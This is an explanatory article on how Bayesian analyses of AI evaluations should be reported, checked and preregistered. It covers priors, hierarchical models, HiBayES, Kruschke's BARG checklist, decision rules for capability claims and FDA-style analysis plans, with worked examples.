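# Reporting and reproducibility standards for Bayesian analyses of AI evaluations

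## Capability claims that rest on a posterior

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model does when given a task, such as answering an exam question, repairing software or breaking into a practice computer network. Developers, government institutes and academics run evaluations to compare models and to judge whether a model is safe to release. They usually publish the outcome as one percentage, but some now publish a posterior instead, which is a probability distribution over an unknown quantity, such as the model's true success rate, given the test results. Evaluators can use a posterior to make posterior-based capability claims, which are statements about what a model can or cannot do, such as "there is a 95% probability that this model succeeds less than one time in ten".

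A capability claim that rests on a posterior depends on the test results, on the analyst's choice of statistical model and prior (the probability distribution for the unknown quantity before the results come in), and usually on software that only approximates the posterior. Two competent analysts can therefore start from the same results and make different claims. Reporting and reproducibility standards specify what an analyst has to disclose, fix in advance and release, so that an outsider can find out why the claims differ. Other sciences already have standards of this kind, among them the Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines (BARG), which the psychologist John Kruschke published in 2021.

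### What evaluation data look like

The data form a table of attempts. Each row records an AI model, a task, the settings of the run and a score, which in most evaluations is pass or fail.

Evaluation data are nested. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe repeated attempts within tasks, tasks within subdomains, and subdomains within domains such as coding or reasoning, with several AI models attempting the same tasks. For agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use a similar hierarchy of scenarios, instances and samples. Repeated attempts matter because a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* attributes this to random sampling when language models generate text, to hardware that does not compute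 identically on every run, to randomness in the test environment and to the evaluation procedure itself.

An average over all the rows doesn't show where the variation comes from. A model has a 50% success rate if it always passes half of its tasks and always fails the other half, or if it passes each task half the time. Real agents look more like the first case. Luettgau and colleagues ran four models from 2024 and 2025 on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 multi-step tasks, with ten attempts per task. On most tasks, a model either passed all ten attempts or failed all ten.

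### From 20 failures to a probability

Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a dangerous task, and the evaluator wants to claim at least a 95% probability that the model's true success rate is below 10%.

The analysis starts with the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed results for each value of the unknown quantity, here the true success rate θ. If the attempts are independent and θ stays the same, the probability of 20 straight failures is (1 − θ)^20, which is 82% when θ is 1%, 36% when θ is 5% and 12% when θ is 10%. A model that succeeds one time in ten would therefore fail all 20 attempts in about one of every eight evaluations.

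A common default is the uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable before any data are observed. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. Van de Schoot, Depaoli and colleagues describe the resulting posterior as a compromise between prior knowledge and observed evidence in *Bayesian statistics and modelling* (2021).

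For pass/fail data the calculation has a neat form. The uniform prior is the same thing as a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1, or Beta(1, 1), and each success adds 1 to the first parameter while each failure adds 1 to the second. Twenty failures give Beta(1, 21). The posterior probability that θ is below 10% is then

P(θ < 0.1) = 1 − 0.9^21 ≈ 0.891,

or 89.1%. The claim fails. With n straight failures the probability is 1 − 0.9^(n+1), which first passes 95% at n = 28 (27 failures give 94.8%, and 28 give 95.3%).

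The evaluator can also report a credible interval, a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. After 20 failures, 95% of the posterior lies between 0% and 13.3%. Analysts often choose the narrowest such range, called the highest posterior density interval (HPDI).

The standard error taught in introductory statistics courses is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate. It is zero when p is zero, so on these data it gives a useless interval of 0% to 0%. The method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which concerns large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) shows that CLT-based methods usually underestimate uncertainty, often badly, when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points.

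The bootstrap, which simulates new datasets by drawing rows from the original with replacement, has the same problem, because every resample of 20 failures is also 20 failures. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measures the general problem in simulations. For pass/fail data, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value 69% of the time with 15 data points and 91% of the time with 100. The shortfall was smaller on data from real evaluations, where the intervals contained the true value 85.5% of the time with 15 points.

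None of this requires Bayesian statistics. The Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian formula that remains sensible when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%, runs from 0% to about 16% after 20 failures in 20 attempts. In the simulations in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), its coverage stayed close to the nominal 95% even with a single run per test configuration. The posterior adds a direct probability for the statement the evaluator wants to make and a natural way to extend the analysis to many tasks at once.

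### Many tasks, partial pooling and MCMC

Suppose the same 20 failures came from five attempts at each of four tasks. An evaluator who analyses each task separately, with a uniform prior, gets a Beta(1, 6) posterior for each, and the probability that a given task's success rate is below 10% is 47%. An evaluator who pools the attempts gets 89.1% again, but must assume that all four tasks have the same success rate.

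A hierarchical model falls between these extremes. It treats the tasks' success rates as draws from a shared distribution and estimates both together, so results on one task inform the estimates for others. This approach, called partial pooling, pulls each task's estimate towards the group average, an effect known as shrinkage.

In the simplest case, the shared distribution is already known, say Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b). A task with s successes in n attempts then has a posterior mean of (a + s)/(a + b + n). This is a weighted average of the task's observed success rate and the group mean. The observed rate has weight n/(n + a + b), so it counts for more as attempts accumulate. For example, Beta(2, 8) has a group mean of 20%. If the model fails a task on all 5 attempts, its estimated success rate on that task is 13%. If it fails on all 50 of 50 attempts, the estimate is 3%.

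In practice nobody knows the shared distribution in advance, so its parameters become unknowns with priors of their own, and the number of unknowns grows quickly. The GAIA analysis by Luettgau and colleagues has one effect for each of the 165 tasks, plus effects for the AI model, the difficulty level and the amount of reasoning the AI model may do. The rescaling step in Bayes' theorem now requires an integral over all the unknowns together, and no formula gives the answer for statistical models like this one. Trying every combination of values is also infeasible, because ten trial values for each of the task effects alone would make 10^165 combinations.

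Analysts estimate posterior probabilities with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that, in the long run, sample each region of possible values in proportion to its posterior probability. If 8,910 of 10,000 draws have a success rate below 10%, the estimated probability that the rate is below 10% is 89.1%. Luettgau and colleagues suggest running four separate chains by default, discarding 2,000 warm-up draws from each and keeping the next 2,000 to 4,000. A chain can miss part of the posterior, so analysts check for signs of this using statistics such as R-hat and effective sample size.

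### Why evaluators use hierarchical models

Cost is a large part of the reason. According to the *HiBayES* page of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, a single task in an agentic evaluation often costs hundreds of US dollars in tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. At $200 an attempt, the eight further failures needed to support the claim about the dangerous task would cost $1,600, and the same number of attempts on each of 50 such tasks would cost $80,000. Rare successes add to the cost, because estimating the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) can then take many attempts per task. *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* addresses this problem by pooling information across tasks.

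Intervals can also be too narrow when an analysis ignores nesting, such as repeated runs within configurations of a test environment and configurations within scenarios. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* shows the size of this effect with simulated data that imitate results from DigiWorld, a test suite for agents that operate a computer. When a bootstrap resampled only the repeated runs, its 95% intervals for the overall score contained the true value 17% of the time. Coverage rose to 56% when the bootstrap also resampled the configurations, and to 95% when it resampled the scenarios as well.

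HiBayES is AISI's framework for analysing nested data of this kind. The name refers to both a paper by Luettgau and colleagues and a Python package. The framework's core statistical model is a hierarchical generalised linear model. In the GAIA analysis, for instance, the log-odds of success are the sum of effects for the AI model, difficulty, reasoning effort and task. The package reads logs from Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, fits statistical models to them and produces plots and tables. Its developers intend it for analysts who have already explored their data and chosen candidate models. The *Getting Started* page still describes the package as a work in progress and warns of bugs.

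In one example, Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items, and obtained posterior means of 47% and 84%. A plain average over all the items is about 78%, because reasoning items outnumber coding items by more than five to one. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance at roughly 65%, midway between the two domains despite the unequal item counts. Luettgau and colleagues call the plain average an overestimate, which seems too strong. The average over items and the average over domains are different estimands (the exact quantities that an analysis sets out to estimate), and an evaluator could reasonably want either. It would be a mistake to report "overall performance" without saying which average it refers to.

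In their comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, ordinary t-tests found differences on two, DS-1000 and BoolQ, and the hierarchical model found similar ones. With hundreds or thousands of items per benchmark, the choice of method hardly affected which differences turned up, so the case for hierarchical models has to come from small samples.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (ICML 2026) compares four methods: "naive" confidence intervals; a bootstrap that resamples individual items; a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups such as tasks; and hierarchical Bayesian models. It tests them on two question-and-answer benchmarks and one agentic benchmark, where it also compares them under low-data conditions. The methods that ignored the hierarchy gave biased performance estimates, which can make two models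 look different when they are not. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its point estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models were less biased on the question-and-answer benchmarks and the most stable on the agentic one, where their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of the cluster bootstrap.

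The fourfold figure measures how stable the estimates are, not how accurate. Partial pooling and priors stabilize estimates by design, whether or not those estimates are correct. The four methods also do not include a bootstrap that resamples at every level of the hierarchy, the variant that reached 95% coverage in the DigiWorld simulations. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) treats that variant as a separate method and describes it as more conservative than the cluster bootstrap. So there is good evidence that an analysis must respect the nesting, but weaker evidence that it must use a Bayesian model to do so. An evaluator who chooses a Bayesian model must disclose some choices that simpler methods do not require.

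### The choices between data and claim

A reader who sees only "95% probability that the success rate is below 10%" cannot reconstruct how the evaluator reached that conclusion. The claim depends on at least five choices, and small changes to some of them can overturn it.

The evaluator first decides which attempts count, because runs crash, graders make mistakes, and agents sometimes reach a goal in a way the test's designers did not intend. Suppose the evaluator records 28 failures and discards one success as a grading error. The claim passes with a posterior probability of 95.3%. With the success restored, the posterior is Beta(2, 29), the probability drops to 82%, and the claim fails. Outside readers cannot see the discarded result unless the evaluator discloses it.

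The likelihood is also a choice. The binomial likelihood in the running example assumes independent attempts with one fixed success rate. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, point out that repeated evaluations often vary more than this assumption allows, especially with agents. They found that a beta-binomial likelihood, which lets the success rate vary, fit markedly better on the benchmarks AIME 2025 and Toolathlon. Luettgau and colleagues reached the same conclusion on GAIA. If the 20 attempts in the running example share a cause of failure, such as a badly written prompt, they carry less information than 20 independent attempts would, and 89.1% is too high.

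The uniform prior contains an assumption despite looking neutral, because before any data it gives even odds that the model succeeds at the dangerous task more than half the time. Luettgau and colleagues doubt that uniform priors are often reasonable, because evaluators usually know something about how hard a task is and how similar models have performed. Van de Schoot and colleagues add that no prior is truly non-informative, and that with small samples the prior can have a very large effect on the posterior.

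The posterior for 20 failures needs no sampler, but a hierarchical model does, and its result depends on the algorithm, the number of draws and the warnings the analyst chose to tolerate. A divergence warning means that a simulated path broke down, so the draws may have missed part of the posterior. Luettgau and colleagues advise that there should ideally be no divergences, but the example configuration on the *Getting Started* page raises a flag only when there are more than five.

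The last choice is the threshold at which a posterior supports a claim. Luettgau and colleagues argue for a probabilistic rule using a hypothetical danger line at 25% correct answers, because few people would call a model at 24.9% harmless and a model at 25.1% risky. A probabilistic rule moves the sharp cutoff but still has one, as the difference between 27 and 28 failures shows. The evaluator also still chooses the numbers, so the 20 failures that cannot support a claim that the success rate is below 10% would support a claim that it is below 15%, with a probability of 96.7%.

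Rules for comparing models need the same scrutiny. Luettgau and colleagues call two models equivalent when the narrower of their two HPDIs lies wholly inside the wider one. The model that failed 20 times out of 20 has an interval from 0% to 13.3%. A model that succeeded 60 times in 1,000 has an interval from about 4.6% to 7.6%, so the two count as equivalent under this rule. They do so only because the evaluator tested the first model too few times to narrow its interval.

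In the HiBayES package, most of these choices are lines in a configuration file, such as instructions to drop rows with missing values, fit particular statistical models and run particular checks. The file is short enough to publish, but it would not include the evaluator's reasons or show whether the evaluator tried other settings first.

### Three senses of checking a result

People who ask whether a result "reproduces" can mean quite different things, and each calls for different materials.

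Computational reproducibility means getting the same reported results from the same data and code. An outsider can reproduce the running example with only the counts, the prior and a calculator. For a hierarchical model, they need the table of attempts, the code and the software versions, and should still expect small differences because MCMC draws are random. Reproducing the results shows that the evaluator did the calculation as described, but it isn't evidence that the calculation was sensible.

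A claim is robust if its conclusion holds under a different but defensible analysis of the same data. The outsider might replace the binomial likelihood with a beta-binomial one, or restore the excluded attempts. A claim can be reproducible and still fail this test, as the one based on 28 failures and one discarded success would.

Replication requires new data, either from new attempts at the same task or from new tasks of the same kind. If a second team ran 20 more attempts at the dangerous task and saw 20 more failures, the combined posterior would put 98.7% of its probability below a 10% success rate, and the evaluator's claim would stand. One success among the new attempts would lower that figure to 92.6%, and the claim would fail again. Replication is the hardest of these checks for outsiders because they need access to the AI model and the task, and they may get neither when the task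 is dangerous.

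## The case for a fixed list of things to report

An outsider can rerun, vary or repeat an analysis only if the evaluator has described it fully. One way to get full descriptions is a standard list of items that every report must cover. Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, argues for such a list because a Bayesian analysis has many steps, and analysts easily skip one or forget to write it down, so other people can't follow or reproduce the work. He thinks Bayesian analyses may be especially prone to this because many applied researchers are new to them. Researchers tend to believe that they already report everything important, but surveys of published papers suggest that many do not.

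A list lets a reviewer point to an omission as a fault. If a report on the 20 failed attempts never mentions a prior, a reviewer without a list has to guess whether the evaluator used a uniform prior, used something else or never thought about it. In a short post, *Clear and reproducible Bayesian statistical reports*, Kruschke also recommends the list to authors because working through it can catch errors in the analysis. He says he has found many such problems in his own write-ups.

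### From seven items to six steps

Several early lists came from medicine. Sung, Hayden and colleagues (2005) proposed ROBUST (Reporting of Bayes Used in Clinical Studies) in *Seven items were identified for inclusion when reporting a Bayesian analysis*. It lists the seven items that experts considered most important. Three concern the prior: what it was, why the analyst chose it, and how the results change under a different one. The other four are the statistical model, the technique used to fit it, a central estimate, and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. ROBUST has no item on convergence, decisions or code.

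The methodologists Sarah Depaoli and Rens van de Schoot then wrote WAMBS (When to Worry and how to Avoid the Misuse of Bayesian Statistics), a ten-point checklist for both doing an analysis and writing it up. Utrecht University's slides for a 2023 summer school, *Day2 WAMBS version Summerschool 2023*, group the points into checks before the analysis, checks before interpreting the results, the influence of priors, and steps after interpretation. A later book chapter, *A Tutorial on Using The Wambs Checklist*, added prior and posterior predictive checks.

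Van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2020) objected in *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis* that existing guidelines were too brief, too specific to one field or limited to complex methods, or left out part of the process. They wrote their own for users of JASP, a free statistics program, covering how to plan, carry out, interpret and report an analysis. Kruschke's BARG (2021) included much of what was in the earlier lists and added detail on MCMC, decisions and what to post online.

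AI researchers already had a shorter version of this advice by then. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), written for people who build language-processing systems, recommends briefly explaining why the analysis is Bayesian, and clearly describing and justifying the hierarchical model and its priors.

### BARG applied to an AI evaluation

Kruschke wrote BARG for Bayesian analyses in general. The table translates its preamble and six steps into the terms of an AI evaluation.

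| BARG step | What an AI evaluation report would state | What a reviewer could then check |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble: reasons and goals | Why the analysis is Bayesian; whether the aim is to measure performance on these tasks, predict performance on others, or choose between hypotheses | Whether the conclusion goes further than the stated aim |
| 1. Statistical model | What one row of data and one score represent; the likelihood; each level of the hierarchy; each prior, with a reason and a prior predictive check | Whether the likelihood suits repeated attempts; whether the priors imply believable success rates |
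| 2. Computation | Software, R-hat and effective sample size for every reported quantity | Whether the sampler worked well enough to support the reported figures |
| 3. Posterior | A posterior predictive check; a central estimate and a credible interval, with the type and probability of the interval | Whether the fitted model reproduces the main patterns in the scores; whether intervals in two reports are comparable |
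| 4. Decisions | Why the evaluator needs to decide anything; the cost of each error; the smallest difference that matters; the required probability | Whether the claim meets its own criterion; whether another reasonable criterion would reverse it |
| 5. Sensitivity | The claim recalculated under other defensible priors | Whether the claim survives |
| 6. Reproducibility | Code, data, software versions and random seeds in a public repository | Whether the posted files produce the reported numbers |

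The preamble establishes whether the report's claims are descriptive or predictive. An evaluator who gives a success rate for the 165 tasks in GAIA describes results on that benchmark. If the evaluator uses that rate to forecast how the model will perform for customers, the claim is a prediction, and Kruschke wants the evaluator to state how far the statistical model should extrapolate. Luettgau and colleagues move from description to prediction when they say that hierarchical estimates let evaluators generalize more confidently to real-world deployment. Partial pooling may well help with new tasks that resemble the tested ones, but the data in their paper all come from benchmarks.

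Explaining why an analysis is Bayesian takes little space. *LearnLM* (2024), a report on improving Google's Gemini models for education, explains in one sentence that Bayesian methods give direct probabilities for hypotheses. It then adds that its regressions are hierarchical because the same people tested and rated each system several times.

Step 1 calls for the exact formula of every prior because a verbal description isn't enough to show how strong a prior is. In the HiBayES paper, Luettgau and colleagues call all the priors in their first analysis of Claude 3.5 Sonnet "mildly informative", and readers can check that description only because the paper also prints the formulas. The prior on how far the success rates for coding and reasoning can differ is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds. When success rates are near 50%, data simulated from this prior have an average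 gap of only about two percentage points between the two domains. The measured gap was 37 points. The thousands of items in that analysis outweighed the prior, but 20 attempts probably would not have.

In step 3, Kruschke asks analysts to say whether an interval is density-based, like the HPDI, or quantile-based (the range that leaves 2.5% of the posterior on each side). Omitting this detail can change how a result looks. After 20 failures, the HPDI runs from 0% to 13.3% and the quantile-based interval from 0.1% to 16.1%, so a danger line at 15% falls outside the first interval but inside the second. The quantile-based interval also leaves out 0%, the most probable value.

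### Turning a posterior into a decision

Capability claims usually involve a decision, such as whether to call a model safe enough or better than its predecessor. Kruschke keeps such decisions separate from the posterior. A decision depends on both the posterior and how bad each possible error would be, so two people can accept the same posterior and still decide differently. A report that gives the full posterior lets readers apply their own criterion.

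Kruschke therefore asks analysts to consider whether they need to announce a decision. Aczel, Hoekstra and colleagues disagree among themselves about this in *Discussion points for Bayesian inference* (2020), and some would leave decisions to policymakers. Evaluators can't always do that, because some developers' safety frameworks attach consequences to a capability threshold, and someone has to judge whether the model has crossed it.

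**Loss function.** A loss function assigns a cost to each possible error. Suppose an evaluator regards the model in the running example as safe if its true success rate at the dangerous task is below 10%, and let p be the posterior probability of that. Suppose also that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is C times as costly as wrongly holding back a safe one. The expected cost of clearing the model is C(1 − p), and the expected cost of holding it back is p. Clearing it is the better choice when

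p / (1 − p) > C.

An evaluator who requires a probability of 95% treats a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a false alarm (C = 19). The 20 failures give p = 89.1%, which is enough if C is below about 8. Someone who thinks a missed danger is 100 times as bad should require a probability above 99%. Kruschke observes that behavioural researchers rarely specify how bad each kind of error is, and AI evaluators may find such judgements hard to defend too. They can still publish the ratio that their threshold implies.

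A **region of practical equivalence** (ROPE) is Kruschke's term for a range of values so close to a reference value that the difference has no practical importance. For a comparison of two AI models, the reference value is a difference of zero, and the ROPE might run from −5 to +5 percentage points. The report should give the limits, the reason for them and the share of the posterior that has to fall inside. The reason should concern consequences, for example that a gain of less than 5 points would not change which safeguards a developer applies. Kruschke wants the analyst to set the limits before seeing the results, and wants any decision rule to be able to accept "no difference" as well as reject it.

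An evaluator who estimates a success rate needs to state the threshold probability at which a claim passes. An evaluator who tests a hypothesis has to report more. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model cannot do the dangerous task at all (θ = 0), and the alternative is a uniform prior on every success rate from 0% to 100%. The probability of 20 failures in 20 attempts is 1 under the hypothesis and averages 1/21 under the alternative. The ratio of the two, called the Bayes factor, is 21 in favour of the hypothesis.

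A Bayes factor multiplies the odds a reader held before seeing the data. With a Bayes factor of 21, a reader who gave the hypothesis a 50% chance should now give it 95.5%, and a reader who gave it 20% should now give it 84%. Kruschke recommends publishing the lowest prior probability that brings the posterior probability up to the threshold for accepting the claim. For a 95% threshold, that prior is 47.5% here, so a reader who started lower should not accept the claim by that standard.

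Two analyses of the same 20 failures have produced a 95.5% probability that the model can never do the task and an 89.1% probability that it succeeds less than one time in ten. The first claim is much stronger, yet it gets the higher probability because that analysis places half of its prior probability on a success rate of exactly zero. Van Doorn and colleagues warn that Bayes factors and credible intervals serve different purposes and can lead to different conclusions. This is a good reason to follow Kruschke's rule that anyone who reports a decision about a hypothesis should also report the estimate.

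Standard thresholds remain controversial. Aczel and colleagues list several arguments against them, including that a threshold alone does not account for costs. One of the twelve authors favours thresholds as a convention that makes decisions easier.

### When one interval lies inside another

Two proposals for AI evaluation replace these criteria with a comparison of intervals. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which presents a Bayesian method for scoring repeated attempts at benchmark questions, recommends declaring a difference between models only when their credible intervals do not overlap. Luettgau and colleagues use the same rule for differences, but they also treat nested intervals as evidence of equivalent performance and partial overlap as inconclusive. They present the equivalence rule as a major advantage over significance tests, which cannot support a finding of equality. Kruschke also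 wants analyses to be able to support such a finding, but the nested-interval rule doesn't make this possible.

Suppose model A passes 11 of 22 attempts and model B passes 311 of 622, with a uniform prior for each. Both posteriors centre on 0.50, with standard deviations of 0.10 for A and 0.02 for B. The 95% interval is about 31% to 69% for A and about 46% to 54% for B. B's interval lies inside A's, so under the rule, the models count as equivalent.

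The question is how far apart the two success rates might be, and the posterior of the difference answers it. If the two posteriors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is

√(0.10² + 0.02²) ≈ 0.102,

and the 95% interval for the difference is about ±1.96 × 0.102, or ±0.20. Either model could be up to 20 percentage points better than the other. With a ROPE of ±5 points, only about 37% of the posterior falls inside, and there is roughly a one in three chance that the gap exceeds 10 points. Nobody should describe that as evidence of equal performance. To place 95% of the posterior inside the ROPE, the evaluator would need about 770 attempts per model, even if both models again passed exactly half.

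More data can also reverse the rule's result. If A passes 13 of 22 attempts, its interval is about 39% to 78%, which still contains B's interval, so the models count as equivalent. If A keeps the same success rate over 622 attempts, its interval shrinks to about 55% to 63%, and the models count as different. A developer who wants to report that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one could get that result by testing the new one less. In the extreme case, two models that are each tested once and fail have identical intervals and count as equivalent.

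Declaring a difference only when two models' 95% intervals don't overlap errs in the other direction, toward caution. Suppose the models have posterior means of 50% and 66%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their intervals, 40% to 60% and 56% to 76%, overlap, so the result counts as inconclusive under this rule. Yet the 95% interval for the difference runs from 2 to 30 points, and the probability that the second model is better is 98.8%. Requiring the intervals to separate makes false claims of a difference rarer, but it discards useful evidence.

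Even a reader who knows both models' intervals exactly cannot work out the interval for the difference from them. Models usually attempt the same tasks, so uncertainty about how hard those tasks are affects both estimates in the same direction. If the two posteriors in the last example had a correlation of 0.8, the separate intervals would be the same, but the 95% interval for the difference would be 16 points plus or minus 6, instead of plus or minus 14.

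The remedy takes almost no extra work. Each MCMC draw contains a success rate for each model, so the evaluator can subtract one from the other in every draw and summarize the differences. The report can then give the median difference, its credible interval, the probability that one model is better and the probability that the difference lies inside the ROPE. Machine learning researchers have had a method of this kind for a decade. In *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) analysed the results of two classifiers on many datasets together and calculated the posterior probability that their accuracies were practically equivalent.

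### What the list leaves out

Kruschke assumes that researchers honestly report all relevant data and analyses. He says that BARG does not aim to prevent selective reporting and does not cover study design. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, an entry in the EQUATOR Network's library of health research guidelines, also limits BARG's scope to statistical methods and analyses.

This leaves a large gap, because a report could satisfy every item in BARG even if the evaluator published only the most reassuring of several results. For example, an evaluator can claim a success rate below 10% if a model fails 28 attempts in a row, and a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 5% chance of doing that. If the evaluator runs five separate sets of 28 attempts and publishes only the most reassuring one, the chance of getting that result rises to 24%.

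AI evaluations also depend on details that have no item of their own in BARG. Step 1 requires an explanation of the variables in the data, which could cover some of these details if read generously. But an evaluator could leave out a setting that stays the same on every row without breaking the rule, because that setting never becomes a variable in the statistical model. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* finds a similar gap for methods that bring outside data into a trial, which neither BARG nor ROBUST targets. An AI supplement to BARG would need at least four items.

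**Model version.** Developers can update a model without changing its name, so the report should give an exact version or a date. Luettgau and colleagues, for example, print release dates beside GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The report should also record settings that affect the output, such as the system prompt and the amount of randomness in text generation.

**Elicitation and scaffold.** Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model to show its full ability, and a scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory or further attempts. The strength of a claim that a model cannot do something depends on that effort. In the GAIA analysis by Luettgau and colleagues, more reasoning effort improved the results of OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but improved o1's results only on easy and medium tasks. A success rate for either model means little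 unless the report gives the reasoning effort setting. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, listed under *Science of Evaluations* on its website.

**Grader error.** Many evaluators use a second language model, called an autograder, to score answers. AISI warns that autograders can give higher scores to answers that are longer, use a particular style or contain certain keywords, and that evaluators need to test an autograder on the specific task before trusting it. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* calls running statistics directly on raw autograder scores common but far too risky.

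Small grading error rates can change a conclusion near a threshold. Suppose a grader never passes a failed attempt but misses one in ten successes. The likelihood of 28 recorded failures becomes (1 − 0.9θ)^28, and the probability that the true success rate is below 10% drops from 95.3% to 93.5%, so the claim no longer meets the threshold. Readers can make this correction if the report gives the grader's measured error rates. AISI has proposed a Bayesian model that estimates the grader's reliability and the AI model's performance together.

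**Excluded runs.** Evaluators should report how many attempts they planned, how many produced a score and what happened to the others. In the GAIA analysis, two of the models had a single reasoning setting, so ten attempts at every task should have given 1,650 results for each. Luettgau and colleagues list 1,565 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 789 for GPT-4.5-preview, and do not explain the difference. The missing results would do little harm if the budget ran out before the evaluators reached some randomly chosen tasks, but the reported success rates could be too high if the missing runs crashed on long and difficult tasks.

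This kind of disclosure can be brief. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026), a study of how well a medical AI system agrees with human readers, reports that one planned replication failed its computational checks even after a retry. It states in a note to the results table that the summary uses the remaining 99.

### Box-ticking and length

Some statisticians distrust lists because people can follow them without thinking. Aczel and colleagues write, "Step-by-step guidelines and rituals can never substitute for statistical thinking." They did not agree among themselves on a required format. They offer questions for analysts to consider and end by advising them to be ready to explain the reason for every choice.

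Their disagreement with Kruschke is smaller than it sounds. The items they consider helpful in a report include the model and its assumptions, the prior, the likelihood, the posterior and tests of robustness, and nearly all of these appear in BARG. Kruschke himself warns against mindless rituals and says authors should apply his guidelines reflectively. That reply is only partly convincing, because users can follow a guideline without reflecting.

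The wording of an item makes some difference, though. An evaluator asked to justify the prior can answer with a stock phrase such as "mildly informative", but one asked for the prior's formula, or for a plot of data simulated from the prior, has to produce something a reader can test. Readers can also test a count of excluded runs or an interval for a difference. An AI supplement to BARG should therefore list numbers, formulas and files to report wherever possible.

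The other common complaint, that full reporting makes papers too long, has some basis. Kruschke's worked example compares the star ratings of two films, and he concedes that the write-up is extensive for such a simple question. The statistical model has 6 parameters, and its priors contain 27 constants. Word limits also seem to affect what authors disclose. Sung and colleagues found more of their seven items in studies published in journals that set no limit.

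Kruschke's BARG allows some of the reporting to go in appendices and online supplements instead of the main text. *LearnLM* already does this, with a short account of the analysis in the body and the statistical details in an appendix. AI developers and government institutes often publish evaluations on their own websites, where journal word limits don't apply.

The length of a report should also depend on the analysis. *A tutorial on the what, why, and how of Bayesian analysis*, which estimates how common mood and anxiety disorders are in Canada, uses the seven items of ROBUST because its analysis is simple. The evaluation with 20 failures needs no convergence statistics because its posterior is exact, and a full statistical report would fit on a page. A report on a hierarchical model with separate effects for 165 tasks needs an appendix.

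## The case for fixing the analysis before the data arrive

A checklist does not stop an evaluator from publishing only the most reassuring result, or from choosing the analysis that gives the answer they want. In the running example, 20 straight failures under the uniform prior give a probability of only 89.1% that the success rate is below 10%, so the claim does not pass. Beta(½, ½), another common default prior, puts more weight on rates close to 0% and 100%. With that prior, the same 20 failures give 96.1%, and the claim passes. An evaluator who switches priors at this point can still report the new prior, defend it and publish the code. A sensitivity analysis might expose the switch, but the evaluator also decides which alternatives to show.

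Before anyone sees the results, medical researchers set out how they will analyse the data in a dated analysis plan. The reasoning is that a posterior should persuade outsiders only if the analysts chose the prior, the statistical model and the success criterion without knowing which choices would help their case.

### What the FDA asks of drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale, applied this view to Bayesian analyses in *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, a draft with non-binding recommendations published for comment in January 2026. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, tells companies that the draft's main message is the need to justify a Bayesian design, with permission to use one secondary.

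A company should state its success criterion in advance, usually in the form

Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the size of the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the minimum probability. The claim about the dangerous task has the same form with the first inequality reversed: Pr(θ < 0.10) > 0.95.

The FDA describes three ways to choose a and c. A company can set them so that an ineffective drug passes in at most 2.5% of trials, the usual limit on false positives (the Type I error rate) in non-Bayesian drug trials. If the prior accurately summarizes earlier evidence, the company can instead interpret the posterior directly and decide whether the remaining chance that the drug doesn't work is small enough. It can also use a loss function to choose a and c.

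The trial protocol should give the exact form of the prior, the reasons for it, any data it is based on, and the alternative priors that the sensitivity analysis will use. For an MCMC analysis, FDA also wants to know the length of the warm-up, the number of iterations and chains, the convergence diagnostics, and what the analysts will do if the chains fail to converge. A company that estimates its error rates by simulation should submit the simulation code. The company should send all of this to FDA early enough for reviewers to respond before the trial starts. After the trial, the company reports whether the result met the criterion, explains any departure from the planned computation, and gives the random seeds.

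AI evaluators seldom have anyone in the FDA reviewer's role. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still drafting voluntary guidance for them, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. An evaluator can post a plan in a public registry, which proves the plan existed by that date. But registering a plan doesn't put it before a reviewer who would challenge a weak criterion, as the FDA's would.

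### Why the estimand comes first

The other entries in a plan depend on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report under one name. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions that could have been in it.

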